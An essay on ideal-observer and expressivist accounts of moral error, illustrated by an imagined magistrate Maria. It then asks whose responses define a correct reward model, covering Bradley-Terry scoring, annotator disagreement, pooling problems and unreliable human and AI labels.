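Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objects that people lack the knowledge and psychological capacity to take the ideal observer's position, and cannot begin to anticipate its reactions. He presents this as a concern that shaped Hume's ethics. Acts have subtle and distant effects that nobody can foresee, so people who tried to work out the observer's view would disagree just as they do now. Linda Zagzebski has a similar doubt. She thinks anyone can be impartial with effort, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, or how one would react if one were.

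Kawall, who quotes both, replies that people need only predict the observer's reactions. Zoologists can predict how a bat will react without being able to navigate by echoes themselves. Firth also never told people to imitate the observer when they deliberate. The observer would presumably approve of a father who runs into a burning house to save his child without stopping to ask what an ideal observer would think. Other theories have comparable difficulties. A utilitarian, for example, can't foresee every consequence of an act.

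The observer might react to something that nobody would expect, such as judging a white lie differently depending on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall sees no reason to take this possibility seriously, because the best people we know of pay no attention to such things. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 opened a house in New York for people made homeless by the Depression. Day was well informed about poverty and, as far as anyone knows, did not take distant astronomical events into account. Her commitments are therefore good evidence of what a virtuous ideal observer would approve of.

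Some crucial facts remain out of reach, such as the true motives of a very good liar. For such cases, Kawall distinguishes right acts from acts that are justified given what the agent could have known, and he would blame people only for unjustified acts. This answers the worry that the theory holds people to a standard they cannot meet.

Kawall's reply works well for easy cases. Nobody needs omniscience to predict that a normal, impartial person who knew all about an act of torture would be horrified. But Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions, and the comparison with bats has a weakness. Zoologists can check their predictions by watching bats, but nobody has ever checked a prediction about an ideal observer by watching one. Choosing Day as a guide doesn't solve this problem, because someone whose moral responses had shifted might choose a different guide and trust her just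 as much.

Kawall answers that knowledge does not require certainty, or even knowing that one knows. If it did, one would also have to know that one knew that one knew, and so on without end. If Maria's judgments are reliable, they can be knowledge even though she can't prove their reliability. Many philosophers would accept this, but it helps only a judge who is already reliable. Maria wants to know whether she is, and an unreliable judge with the same confidence would say the same things about herself.

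### What Maria can find out

She can learn a good deal by going through Firth's list and looking for particular faults:

1. She reads the file again and finds Rosa's letter, which she had overlooked.
2. She spends a morning at Rosa's farm and realises that she had been picturing only Paul's fields.
3. She asks a clerk to write out an imaginary case in which a stranger diverts the stream and her nephew loses his crop. She finds that she condemns the stranger. Nothing has changed except who did what to whom, so her first verdict depended on Paul's being her nephew.
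4. She puts the papers away for a month and judges the original case again, to see whether her answer is stable.

The third step reveals a conflict in her responses, which she can notice without an ideal observer. She should still consult other people, because she may have faults she would never think to test for. Kawall quotes Marilyn Friedman's observation that a person's prejudice may be obvious to others but hidden from her.

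Suppose Maria now rules that Paul wronged Rosa and should pay for half the lost maize. She has good reason to trust this verdict more than her first, since it no longer depends on the mistakes she has found. Clare could measure how far her colour matches were from the CIE's standard because the CIE had published a table, but nobody has a table of the ideal observer's verdicts, so Maria can't compare hers with them. She may even have overcorrected and become too hard on Paul for fear of favouring him.

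Omar, who has no relatives in the case, reads the same file and says that Paul should pay for all of it. Perhaps one of them still has a fault that neither has noticed, or perhaps ideal observers would disagree too. One of the two may also lack the normal human responses that Firth takes for granted, and "otherwise normal" is the only item on the list that neither can test for.

A fault the magistrates share would be even harder to find. If nobody in either district thinks seasonal workers matter much, neither magistrate will ask about the pickers who lost their wages when Rosa's maize failed. Maria can swap Paul and Rosa as often as she likes without learning that she has left out the pickers.

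## A judge measured against its own improved self

Maria cannot look up an ideal observer's verdict, but she can ask whether she would keep her own if she became a better judge. She has some idea of what would make her better, such as knowing more about the two farms or imagining the winter there more vividly. Her standard is then what she would think after changes she counts as improvements.

Simon Blackburn, who said that universal approval of cruelty would only mean that everyone had deteriorated, uses this idea to explain moral doubt. As an expressivist, he thinks moral judgments express attitudes like disapproval rather than describe facts. With his "quasi-realism", he aims to show that expressivists can still say what ordinary people say about morality, including that some moral judgments are true and others mistaken.

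Bex-Priestley (2018) explains in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that judging it true that stealing is wrong is no different from judging that stealing is wrong, so both can express the same disapproval. An expressivist can also say that torture would be wrong even if everybody liked it, by disapproving now of torture in that situation. Error is harder for an expressivist to explain than truth. If Ben believes that the cat is on the mat and it isn't, he is mistaken, but if he only wants it to be there, he is merely disappointed. When Maria says that Paul wronged Rosa but that she might be mistaken, an expressivist has to explain what she could be worried about.

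In a 1998 book, Blackburn answered by listing qualities he admires: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thought it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So he can think that "perhaps some of my opinions are due to defects" of the same kind. On this account, doubting one's own moral opinion means suspecting that one would give it up if one had more of the qualities one admires.

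### Egan's argument

Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this explains many of our worries about moral error, but not the worry about fundamental error. A belief is stable, in his sense, if no change that its holder would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A person is in fundamental error if she has a stable belief that is mistaken. Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible, is an extreme example. His attitudes are perfectly coherent, and nothing he would call an improvement would change them.

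Applied to Maria, the argument runs as follows:

1. Caligula's belief that torture is right is stable.
2. Maria does not share his standards of improvement, so she can still say that he is mistaken. Other people can therefore be in fundamental error.
3. On Blackburn's account, for one of Maria's own beliefs to be mistaken is for some improving change to lead her to abandon it.
4. If the belief is stable, no improving change would lead her to abandon it.
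5. So none of her stable beliefs can be mistaken, and she can know this without examining any of them.
6. She therefore has a guarantee against a kind of error to which she thinks other people are open.

She may still be wrong about Paul, because her belief about him may not be stable. The conclusion guarantees only that wherever she is wrong, some change she would welcome could correct her. But she cannot say the same of Caligula, and this difference seems to be the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, adds that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism will infer that he has the same guarantee. A Caligula who accepted it would conclude that he could not be fundamentally wrong about torture.

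### What is an improvement and what seems like one

Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument confuses a change that is an improvement with a change that the believer would regard as one. He accepts that a conviction is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but not that it is true if no change its holder could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. Suppose Maria regards talking to seasonal workers as a waste of time. Talking to them might be a real improvement that she would never endorse, so a belief that was stable by her standards could be mistaken.

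Ridge agrees that the original argument slips between the two. But Maria can apply the distinction much more easily to Omar than to herself. She can say that Omar is wrong to think he would judge better if he felt less, but she can't very well say that she would judge better if she felt less and add that she is wrong about this. She can admit that some of her ideas about improvement may be mistaken, though a quasi-realist then has to explain that worry too.

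Blackburn also says that someone with a false belief can always improve by replacing it with the truth. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, objects that this makes the explanation circular, because a mistaken judgment is one that might not survive improvement, and improvement now includes getting rid of mistakes. This resembles the "whatever it takes" specification that Johnston and Wright ruled out for colour. Blackburn may not mind, because he claims to explain only what it is to worry about moral error, not what moral error is. But Maria already knew that it would be better to believe the truth, so this does little to explain her worry.

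Sebastian Köhler restated the problem in 2015 so that it no longer depends on the slip. He asked what state of mind a person is in when they think "this belief of mine is stable, but it might be mistaken". In Bex-Priestley's account of the answer, Maria can easily think that Omar's belief is stable but might be mistaken. She believes that it would survive every change on his list of improvements but might not survive the changes on hers. When she thinks the same about her own belief, there is only one list, so she has to believe both that her belief would survive every change on it and that it might not. Köhler concluded that this is inconsistent.

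Theories that compare values to colours, as McDowell did, face the same problem as expressivism because they have to say whose sensitivity counts. If the speaker decides this by her own standards, she will find it just as hard to suppose that her best responses are mistaken. If the theory instead names a population she might not belong to, she loses the special guarantee against error.

### Would and could

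Ridge tries to show that the thought Köhler calls inconsistent is consistent after all. He begins by distinguishing three things that "stable" could mean, depending on when the believer has to endorse a series of changes:

| Sense | The belief survives every series of changes that its holder would endorse |
|---|---|
| From-now | by the standards she has now |
| Each-stage | at each step, by the standards she has at that step |
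| Endgame | looking back, by the standards she has at the end |

Beddor describes a student, Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that it is wrong to eat meat. Suppose she thinks that reading more philosophy would improve her judgment but that visiting a cattle farm would only play on her feelings. The reading doesn't change her mind about meat, but it persuades her that visits are worthwhile, and a visit then changes her mind. Her belief was stable in the from-now sense but not in the each-stage sense. Endgame stability is an odd requirement, because her belief would fail it if brainwashing could make her give up the belief and be glad of it afterwards. Ridge chooses the each-stage sense because a person whose belief is stable in that sense has no rational way to abandon it.

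He then compares the belief with one about a pen. He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he also allows that he might drop it and it might not fall, since he has not completely ruled out a fairy who keeps it in the air. These thoughts are consistent because "would" concerns only situations close to the actual one, while "might" covers everything he has not ruled out. Similarly, he is confident that no improvement would change his view that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. But he isn't certain, so he can also think he might be mistaken.

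Someone certain that no improvement could overturn her belief could not think this. Ridge replies that such a person is smug whether or not she is an expressivist. Some very able philosophers argue that nothing is really good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight.

Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, finds a gap in this solution. Thinking that a belief is stable and could be mistaken is different from thinking that it could be both stable and mistaken. Similarly, a pen that would fall could fail to fall, but it couldn't both fall and not fall. Ridge explains only the first thought about the belief, but Maria needs the second, because she can already think that Omar's belief could be both stable and mistaken.

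Bex-Priestley reaches the same result with a conditional. Even if Maria is not sure that any of her judgments are stable, an expressivist has to accept that if one of them is, it must be true. A realist, who thinks that moral facts hold independently of her, would not accept this. Ridge had considered a similar move and called it hopeless. He pointed out that when Maria imagines becoming more dogmatic, she still judges that imagined self by her present standards and can say that it would be wrong. That seems right about a future, more dogmatic Maria, but it doesn't help if one of her beliefs is already stable by her present standards without her knowing it. Ridge has shown that she can doubt whether she has reached a stable belief, but not that she can doubt a stable belief once she has it.

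Beddor explains doubt by degrees of confidence rather than by what an improved self would believe. On his view, someone who says "I might be mistaken" expresses some confidence in the opposite opinion. Ava might be 80 per cent confident that eating meat is wrong, and 95 per cent confident on the assumption that her belief would survive full information and careful reflection. The remaining 5 per cent is her doubt that even an idealised Ava would be right, which she can have without inconsistency.

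An expressivist then has to say what it is to be 80 per cent confident that something is wrong. Strength of disapproval alone can't explain this, because Ava could be fairly sure that eating meat is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong. Beddor's solution uses two scales, roughly how severely she plans to blame people who eat meat and how strongly she is committed to that plan. If this works, Maria can have the thought that Köhler ruled out, but no inquiry that she would count as worth making would change her stable belief.

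### Can one live with the guarantee?

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, approaches the charge by asking what is wrong with being smug. He thinks smugness is a vice of people who disagree and have to live together, and that the opposite vice is a craven lack of confidence. He is unashamed of his certainty that torture is wrong, though he notes that many people in history were equally certain of things he rejects. What matters is reciprocity, so Maria is not being smug if she brings as much openness to an argument with Omar as she asks of him, whatever her theory implies about stable beliefs.

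This depends on Maria and Omar being able to persuade each other. Lenman conjectures that disagreements between human beings are seldom fundamental, and says that people who bother to argue normally assume their own disagreement is not fundamental. He imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose morals strike us as strange and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in declaring them wrong and would rather say that they are "just very different". He worries more about people becoming isolated from one another than about their being isolated from the moral truth.

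He seems right about smugness in the everyday sense, but the argument was about what Maria can coherently think, not how she treats Omar. Gamester also asks what would happen if the Others arrived on Earth. We could no longer dismiss them as distant, and we would presumably think that either they or we were wrong.

Bex-Priestley accepts the guarantee, arguing that if expressivism is true, nobody can coherently believe himself to be fundamentally mistaken. He pictures a hall of imaginary judges, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. He admires Irene, who is far ahead of him on both counts. Irene may admire someone else, and the chain may end with Edna, who would not change anything about herself, though Caligula's chain never reaches her. Bex-Priestley's stable opinions are those that everyone on his chain to Edna shares.

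An expressivist could say that everyone's path leads to the same opinions, or that what is true depends on whose path one is on. Bex-Priestley rejects both because he thinks a Caligula who never changed his mind is possible and would still be wrong. So he grants himself a guarantee that he denies to others, namely that he is not beyond correction. He insists that this guarantee is modest, because he still thinks that any of his moral opinions might be false and that many people are better at moral inquiry than he is.

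He even counts this as an advantage over realism. A realist has to explain why her moral faculties are in touch with the truth and Caligula's are not, whereas expressivists can answer that "we think it because we must". But Caligula must also think that his own faculties are in touch with the truth. Bex-Priestley replies that he has access to the truth because he has certain features that make him a fairly decent inquirer, which Caligula lacks, and not because he is himself. That is a better reason, but he has to use his own standards to decide which features those are.

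Maria may also have more than one possible improved self. Irene might admire both Jon and Jerry, whose paths lead to different views. If Maria could settle permanently on making Paul pay half by following one path, and on making him pay all by following another, her standards favour neither verdict. Gamester says that such a question has no determinate answer, just as there may be none to exactly how hard a tap on the shoulder must be to become impermissible.

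He uses the same idea to remove the smugness. A verdict is determinately correct only if Maria's standards favour it and so do the standards of every outlook she would consider reasonable after successful inquiry. If she and Omar are both reasonable and would settle on different sums, neither sum is determinately correct. This gives Omar equal standing, but only because his outlook is reasonable by Maria's standards, which also exclude Caligula's. Gamester thinks this exclusion is principled, because Maria has reasons for it besides the outlook's being different from hers. But someone with badly distorted standards could exclude all her critics in the same way.

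### When the standard of evidence is distorted

Blackburn does not think that torture is wrong because anyone disapproves of it. But a philosopher who wants a response-dependent account of wrongness has to choose between two equations:

*x is wrong if and only if normal judges would disapprove of x in standard conditions.*

*x is wrong if and only if I would disapprove of x after every change that I would count as an improvement.*

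If a population determines who counts as normal, Maria can be wrong however long she reflects, and other people can tell her so. If her own standards of improvement determine what is correct, she can be wrong today, but her stable beliefs cannot be wrong. Lewis's theory of value comes close to this second view when "we" covers only people with the speaker's own dispositions. In a middle case, the facts do not depend on Maria's standards, but she has nothing else to check her beliefs against, so she can be fundamentally wrong without being able to detect it.

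Nora, a magistrate in the next district, is in the middle case. She believes that honest witnesses speak without hesitation, so she treats confidence as the best evidence of truthfulness. She ruled against Lucas, a nervous farmer accused of moving a boundary stone, because his neighbour was so sure he had done it. She is conscientious and reviews her old rulings every year. To be more consistent, she reverses the few in which she believed a hesitant witness. To be better informed, she reads a psychologist's report that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but she gives it little weight because it is full of qualifications. Each review is an improvement by the standards she has at the time and leaves her surer that Lucas moved the stone.

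A dated photograph could show that the stone has never moved. If Nora accepts photographs as evidence, her belief was not stable, and she has found a conflict among her responses. The distortion stays hidden only if it also affects how she judges everything that might correct it.

She might also meet a self-assured colleague who tells her that her beliefs about who is lying are usually wrong. By her own standard, she ought to believe him. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about one's own faculties. If she learns that a faculty is merely unreliable, she should hold the beliefs it gives her less firmly. If she learns that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to produce false beliefs, the only stable course is to suspend judgment. If Nora believes that Lucas moved the stone, the news is evidence that he didn't. If she changes her mind,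 the news counts against her new belief too, provided that it applies to whatever she ends up believing. She also believed her colleague only because he sounded sure, so once she stops trusting confidence, she needs another reason to trust him.

A photograph could show whether Lucas moved the stone, but not whether it would be wrong to evict him for moving it. Nora thinks it would not be wrong, because the neighbour who wants him gone argues firmly and Lucas only stammers. If "wrong" depends on what normal judges would think, and they would condemn the eviction, Nora is mistaken and her colleagues can tell her so. If it depends on what Nora would think after all the changes to herself that she would welcome, and her view would survive them, the eviction is not wrong.

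## Whose responses define a correct reward model

Nora's colleagues can correct her about the eviction only if their responses also help set the standard. AI developers settle a similar question when they hire annotators to compare a language model's answers. The developers use the annotators' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

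*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical request from the public dataset MultiPref, which asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Answer A discusses factors such as style in 356 words, while answer B uses 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. An annotator reads both and marks the better one.

### Turning comparisons into scores

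A reward model is usually a language model with an added part that produces one number, *r*, for each answer to a prompt. A formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, now called the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

The chance of an answer being preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance. If A scores 1 higher, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores 2 higher, 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score would not change these chances, so a single score is uninformative by itself.

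Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, which for each comparison is:

*loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)*

Suppose the reward model scores answer A two points above answer B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.13, and if she chose B, it is 2.13. Averaged over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

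Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show where the Bradley-Terry formula comes from in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Suppose an annotator attaches a fixed value to each answer, a random amount is added to each value whenever she judges, and she picks the answer with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, her choices obey the formula exactly. This describes one slightly inconsistent person reasonably well. But developers normally fit a single set of scores to everybody's choices, so the formula treats disagreement between two people the same way it treats one person's inconsistency.

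### The annotators and their conditions

If we fill in the basic equation from this procedure, it reads:

*Answer A is better than answer B if and only if the annotators would choose A over B, with the interface, instructions and time that the developer gives them.*

Defining the better answer as the one annotators prefer gives them too much authority. If one answer names Paris as the capital of France and another names London, the first is better even if every annotator prefers the second. The definition is more plausible for matters of taste, such as how long an answer about necklaces should be. But reward models learn from both kinds of comparison in the same way, so in practice the annotators' choices set the target for facts as well as tastes.

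The conditions are at least easy to describe, since a developer can write down the instructions and the time limit. But nobody has shown that a paid task on a web page reveals what people value as well as the light of a cloudy noon reveals colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. It warns that an annotator may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong, which is the mistake Nora makes about witnesses.

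The developer's choice of annotators also makes a difference. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, each of which had been judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts whom the dataset's makers had screened. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these. Across the whole dataset, the groups picked opposite winners in 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of pairs, depending on how one breaks ties within a group.

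Preferring the experts would be like relying on Hume's true judges, while preferring the crowdworkers would be closer to a headcount. Neither choice gives a single normal response, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs.

Many of these differences cancel out when the only aim is to rank language models. The six models in MultiPref came out in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. This was partly luck, since Jha calculates that changing the group would change a ten-model ranking 86 per cent of the time. Jha suspects that the choice of group affects a reward model more, because it learns from labels one pair at a time, but did not test this.

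### An instrument or a judge?

A reward model has more in common with a colorimeter than with a judge, even though it takes in an answer and outputs a verdict. The comparison is this report's own analysis, not a claim from the machine-learning literature. A paint factory's colorimeter gives a correct reading if it agrees with the CIE's standard observer, and nobody counts the instrument as an observer.

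A reward model's parameters come from people's choices, as the CIE's table came from people's colour matches. Its score is correct if it predicts those choices. Under the equation above, annotators determine which answer is better, and the reward model only tracks this. If it scores B higher when the annotators would choose A, the reward model is wrong, not the annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

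A reward model is harder to inspect than the CIE's table. Anyone can use the table to work out by hand why two paints match, but a reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and it may predict people's choices from something that merely tends to go with quality, such as length. It also has to score answers unlike any that its annotators saw. So we have much less reason to trust its scores without checking them.

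During training, the reward model's scores replace human choices for far more answers than any annotator will read. This alone need not change what makes an answer better. A factory can use an instrument to match paints for years without asking anyone whether they look the same, and still consider the instrument wrong if people would see a difference. But if developers start to treat a high score as what makes an answer good, the reward model can no longer be mistaken. Its scores would be final, like a football referee's decisions. Few people would accept that, because they want answers that help someone rather than answers that score highly.

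The same issue arises earlier when a language model picks the winner of each pair and a reward model learns from its picks. The reward model then tracks the AI judge's responses, and it tracks people's responses only as well as the judge does. How well the judge does can depend on which people it is compared with. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

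AI judges have standard conditions too, and small changes in them can alter the verdict. Jha gave one judge the same 500 pairs with the same prompt but changed the format for reporting its verdict from a structured record to a single symbol. The judge gave the same verdict only 47.2 per cent of the time. A basic equation that uses this judge therefore has to specify the output format as well as the observer.

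### Are people accurate by definition?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give a reason to keep people involved however good AI judges become. They studied fact-checking, where people have no special authority. Their AI rater, which could search the web, judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly. Individual people averaged 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of people reached 80.6 per cent. People did better than the AI rater only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, scoring 71.3 per cent against its 60.5 per cent. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

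*Human-AI Complementarity* says preferences are different, because here humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)". An earlier blog post of the same name, by the same authors, made this claim about human values. That claim is bolder, because someone can easily be wrong about what she values but hardly about which necklace answer she likes now.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on that post, objected that people answer differently in different contexts. When asked about their own answer, they may reject it and endorse some other process, perhaps one that uses AI. He wrote that this would be a paradox if people were always accurate.

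In their reply, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguished two kinds of accuracy. People can be empirically inaccurate about their own values, for example under time pressure or with poor incentives. By definition, though, a human value has to be one that humans actually hold. If no human would endorse an AI's action even in the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. They conceded that the word "accuracy" might mislead, and suggested saying instead that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values".

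This claim is clearer but much weaker. It moves the standard from what annotators choose in an ordinary task to what people would endorse in the best conditions, which brings back the difficulties of ideal judges. It rules out only actions that nobody would endorse, so if some people would endorse the long answer and others the short one, it rules out neither.

Steiner also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say about its proposals, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without asking people, and pointed out that values change. Both positions seem right. People can use a well-calibrated instrument without consulting observers in a particular case, but someone has to calibrate it against observers and check it later.

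The definitional claim also gives most authority to the person whose preference is in question, but annotators are often strangers guessing what a user would like. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study without this guesswork, in which 87 participants compared answers to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal facts about the participant. On the 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference, an AI judge picked the preferred answer 59.6 per cent of the time and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8 per cent, even though both had access to the personal facts. Both also chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8 per cent.

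The low scores show why the researchers had to use the participants' choices to define which answers were better. If they had used the AI judge instead, they would have concluded that people like personalisation more than they do. The scores don't show that AI cannot predict such preferences, since the better reward model was also an AI.

### What pooling hides

Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators like detail and always choose the long necklace answer, while 40 per cent like brevity and always choose the short one. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to A, its average loss on this pair is:

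*−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)*

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, which requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the scores. Suppose instead that every annotator is torn and chooses A 60 per cent of the time. The pooled labels are the same, so the fitted gap is again 0.41. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only with a smaller gap, which is also how it represents indifference.

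The two cases call for different treatment. If everyone is torn, the language model can give all its users the long answer and nobody will mind much, but if opinion is firmly split, two users in five will get an answer they would always reject. Training tends to make the model give everyone the long answer even when the gap is small, because that answer always scores higher.

Pooled data can't show which case applies. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of annotators could produce the same pooled percentages. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of annotator requires people to rank three or more answers rather than compare two.

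Developers also cannot simply aim for the average of everyone's values. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can always recover that average, even with unlimited data and only two differing annotators. For example, if two annotators each choose A 60 per cent of the time, both have a gap of 0.41, so their average is also 0.41. If one instead chooses A 99.99 per cent of the time and the other 20.01 per cent, the pooled figure is still 60 per cent, but their gaps are about 9.2 and −1.4, which average 3.9. Making the first annotator still more certain can raise the average as far as one likes without changing the pooled figure.

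Split opinions are common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found them in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers looked for the causes in samples of the split pairs. Differences over length contributed to 38 per cent of the splits in the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent in the HelpSteer2 sample, whereas errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent. Most of the dissenting annotators therefore seem to have had different tastes or read the request differently, rather than simply made a mistake.

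Developers often keep only the majority's label, so a 60 to 40 split looks unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way were about as decisive on new pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every annotator's label didn't fix this. Under the formula, divided pairs should have a smaller gap in reward, but this largely failed to carry over to new pairs.

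With three answers, pooling can produce preferences that no scores fit. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To fit these preferences, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. The best a single reward model can do is give all three answers the same score, as if the annotators had no preferences. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that can distinguish more answers fits people's choices better in one respect but also exposes more of these cycles, so a more detailed model is not always an improvement.

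The scores also depend on which other answers happen to be in the dataset. When annotators compare every pair equally often, Procaccia and colleagues explain, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time and draws level with C, and B beats C 65 per cent of the time:

| Answers in the dataset | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
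|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| A, B, C and a paraphrase of C | 53.3% | 56.7% |

Adding the paraphrase puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In terms of the basic equation, the mix of answers is an unspecified condition of observation. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which removes this particular fault.

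### Keeping the disagreement

Halpern and colleagues would replace the single reward model with a small set. For the necklaces, three out of five reward models might score the long answer higher and two the short one, matching the split among annotators. A developer could then train a language model on each and let users choose, much as a relationalist would allow each observer her own unique green. The method preserves the 40 per cent share for the short answer, but it doesn't show whether a distinct 40 per cent of annotators prefer that answer, because it would produce the same five reward models if every annotator were torn between the two.

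Fang and colleagues keep one reward model but have it estimate both a score and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predictions unchanged. They solve this by adding labels for whether an answer meets a low and a high quality threshold. However, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the model was calibrated partly against other models. A wide spread could still mean either that people disagree with one another or that each person's own judgment varies.

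*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to build reward models for particular countries. It gives a minority's label less weight the more strongly a global reward model favours the answer that the minority rejected. The rationale is that a minority's label may reflect either a real cultural preference or a mistake, and that mistakes become more likely as the disagreement grows. This may often be true of careless clicks. But if people in one country firmly reject an answer that everyone else likes, perhaps for religious reasons, the method gives their labels the least weight on the questions where their views are most distinctive. Under Pettit's account of normal conditions, one at least had to explain a difference before discounting a response, whereas this method discounts responses according to the size of the difference, without explaining it.

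### Asking the same person twice

A developer can test whether a 60 per cent majority reflects firm opinions by asking the same annotators the same question again. If their opinions are firm, they will all repeat their choices. But if each annotator is torn, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing the majority answer each time, an annotator's two choices will match only 52 per cent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

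*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of whether people repeat their own judgements. Ten of the participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0 per cent. They repeated 73.9 per cent of the choices where they had first called an answer much better, but only 58.6 per cent of those where they had called it slightly better.

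If each participant had a usual choice for every pair and made it with the same probability on both occasions, 68 per cent agreement would imply a probability of 0.8, leaving aside ties, so one label in five would go against the annotator's own usual choice. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 75 judgments are treated as independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 77 per cent. But these people were judging answers to their own questions, and a stranger's labels would probably be no steadier.

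Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels may not express preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, a person constructs a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, or misunderstands the task. They count only the remaining labels as genuine preferences, and want developers to find out which labels are genuine before deciding how to combine them.

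Their most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases of someone rating an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as products of the task and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent, so these proportions do not describe labels in general.

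A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. It includes two differently worded requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while disabling its safety systems. One annotator rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

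When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of the requests. The more consistent half had rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not random error that would average out. But the consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, because someone who gives every alarming request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who tries to draw finer distinctions has more chances to contradict herself.

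Ghafouri and colleagues also recognise a problem that repeated questions cannot reveal. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If both apply their reading every time, they will pass every test of consistency, even though their responses are shifted relative to each other, like Clare's colour matches. Someone has to ask them what they think the word means to find the difference.

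### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if something went badly wrong with their labels, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

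Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One of them had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

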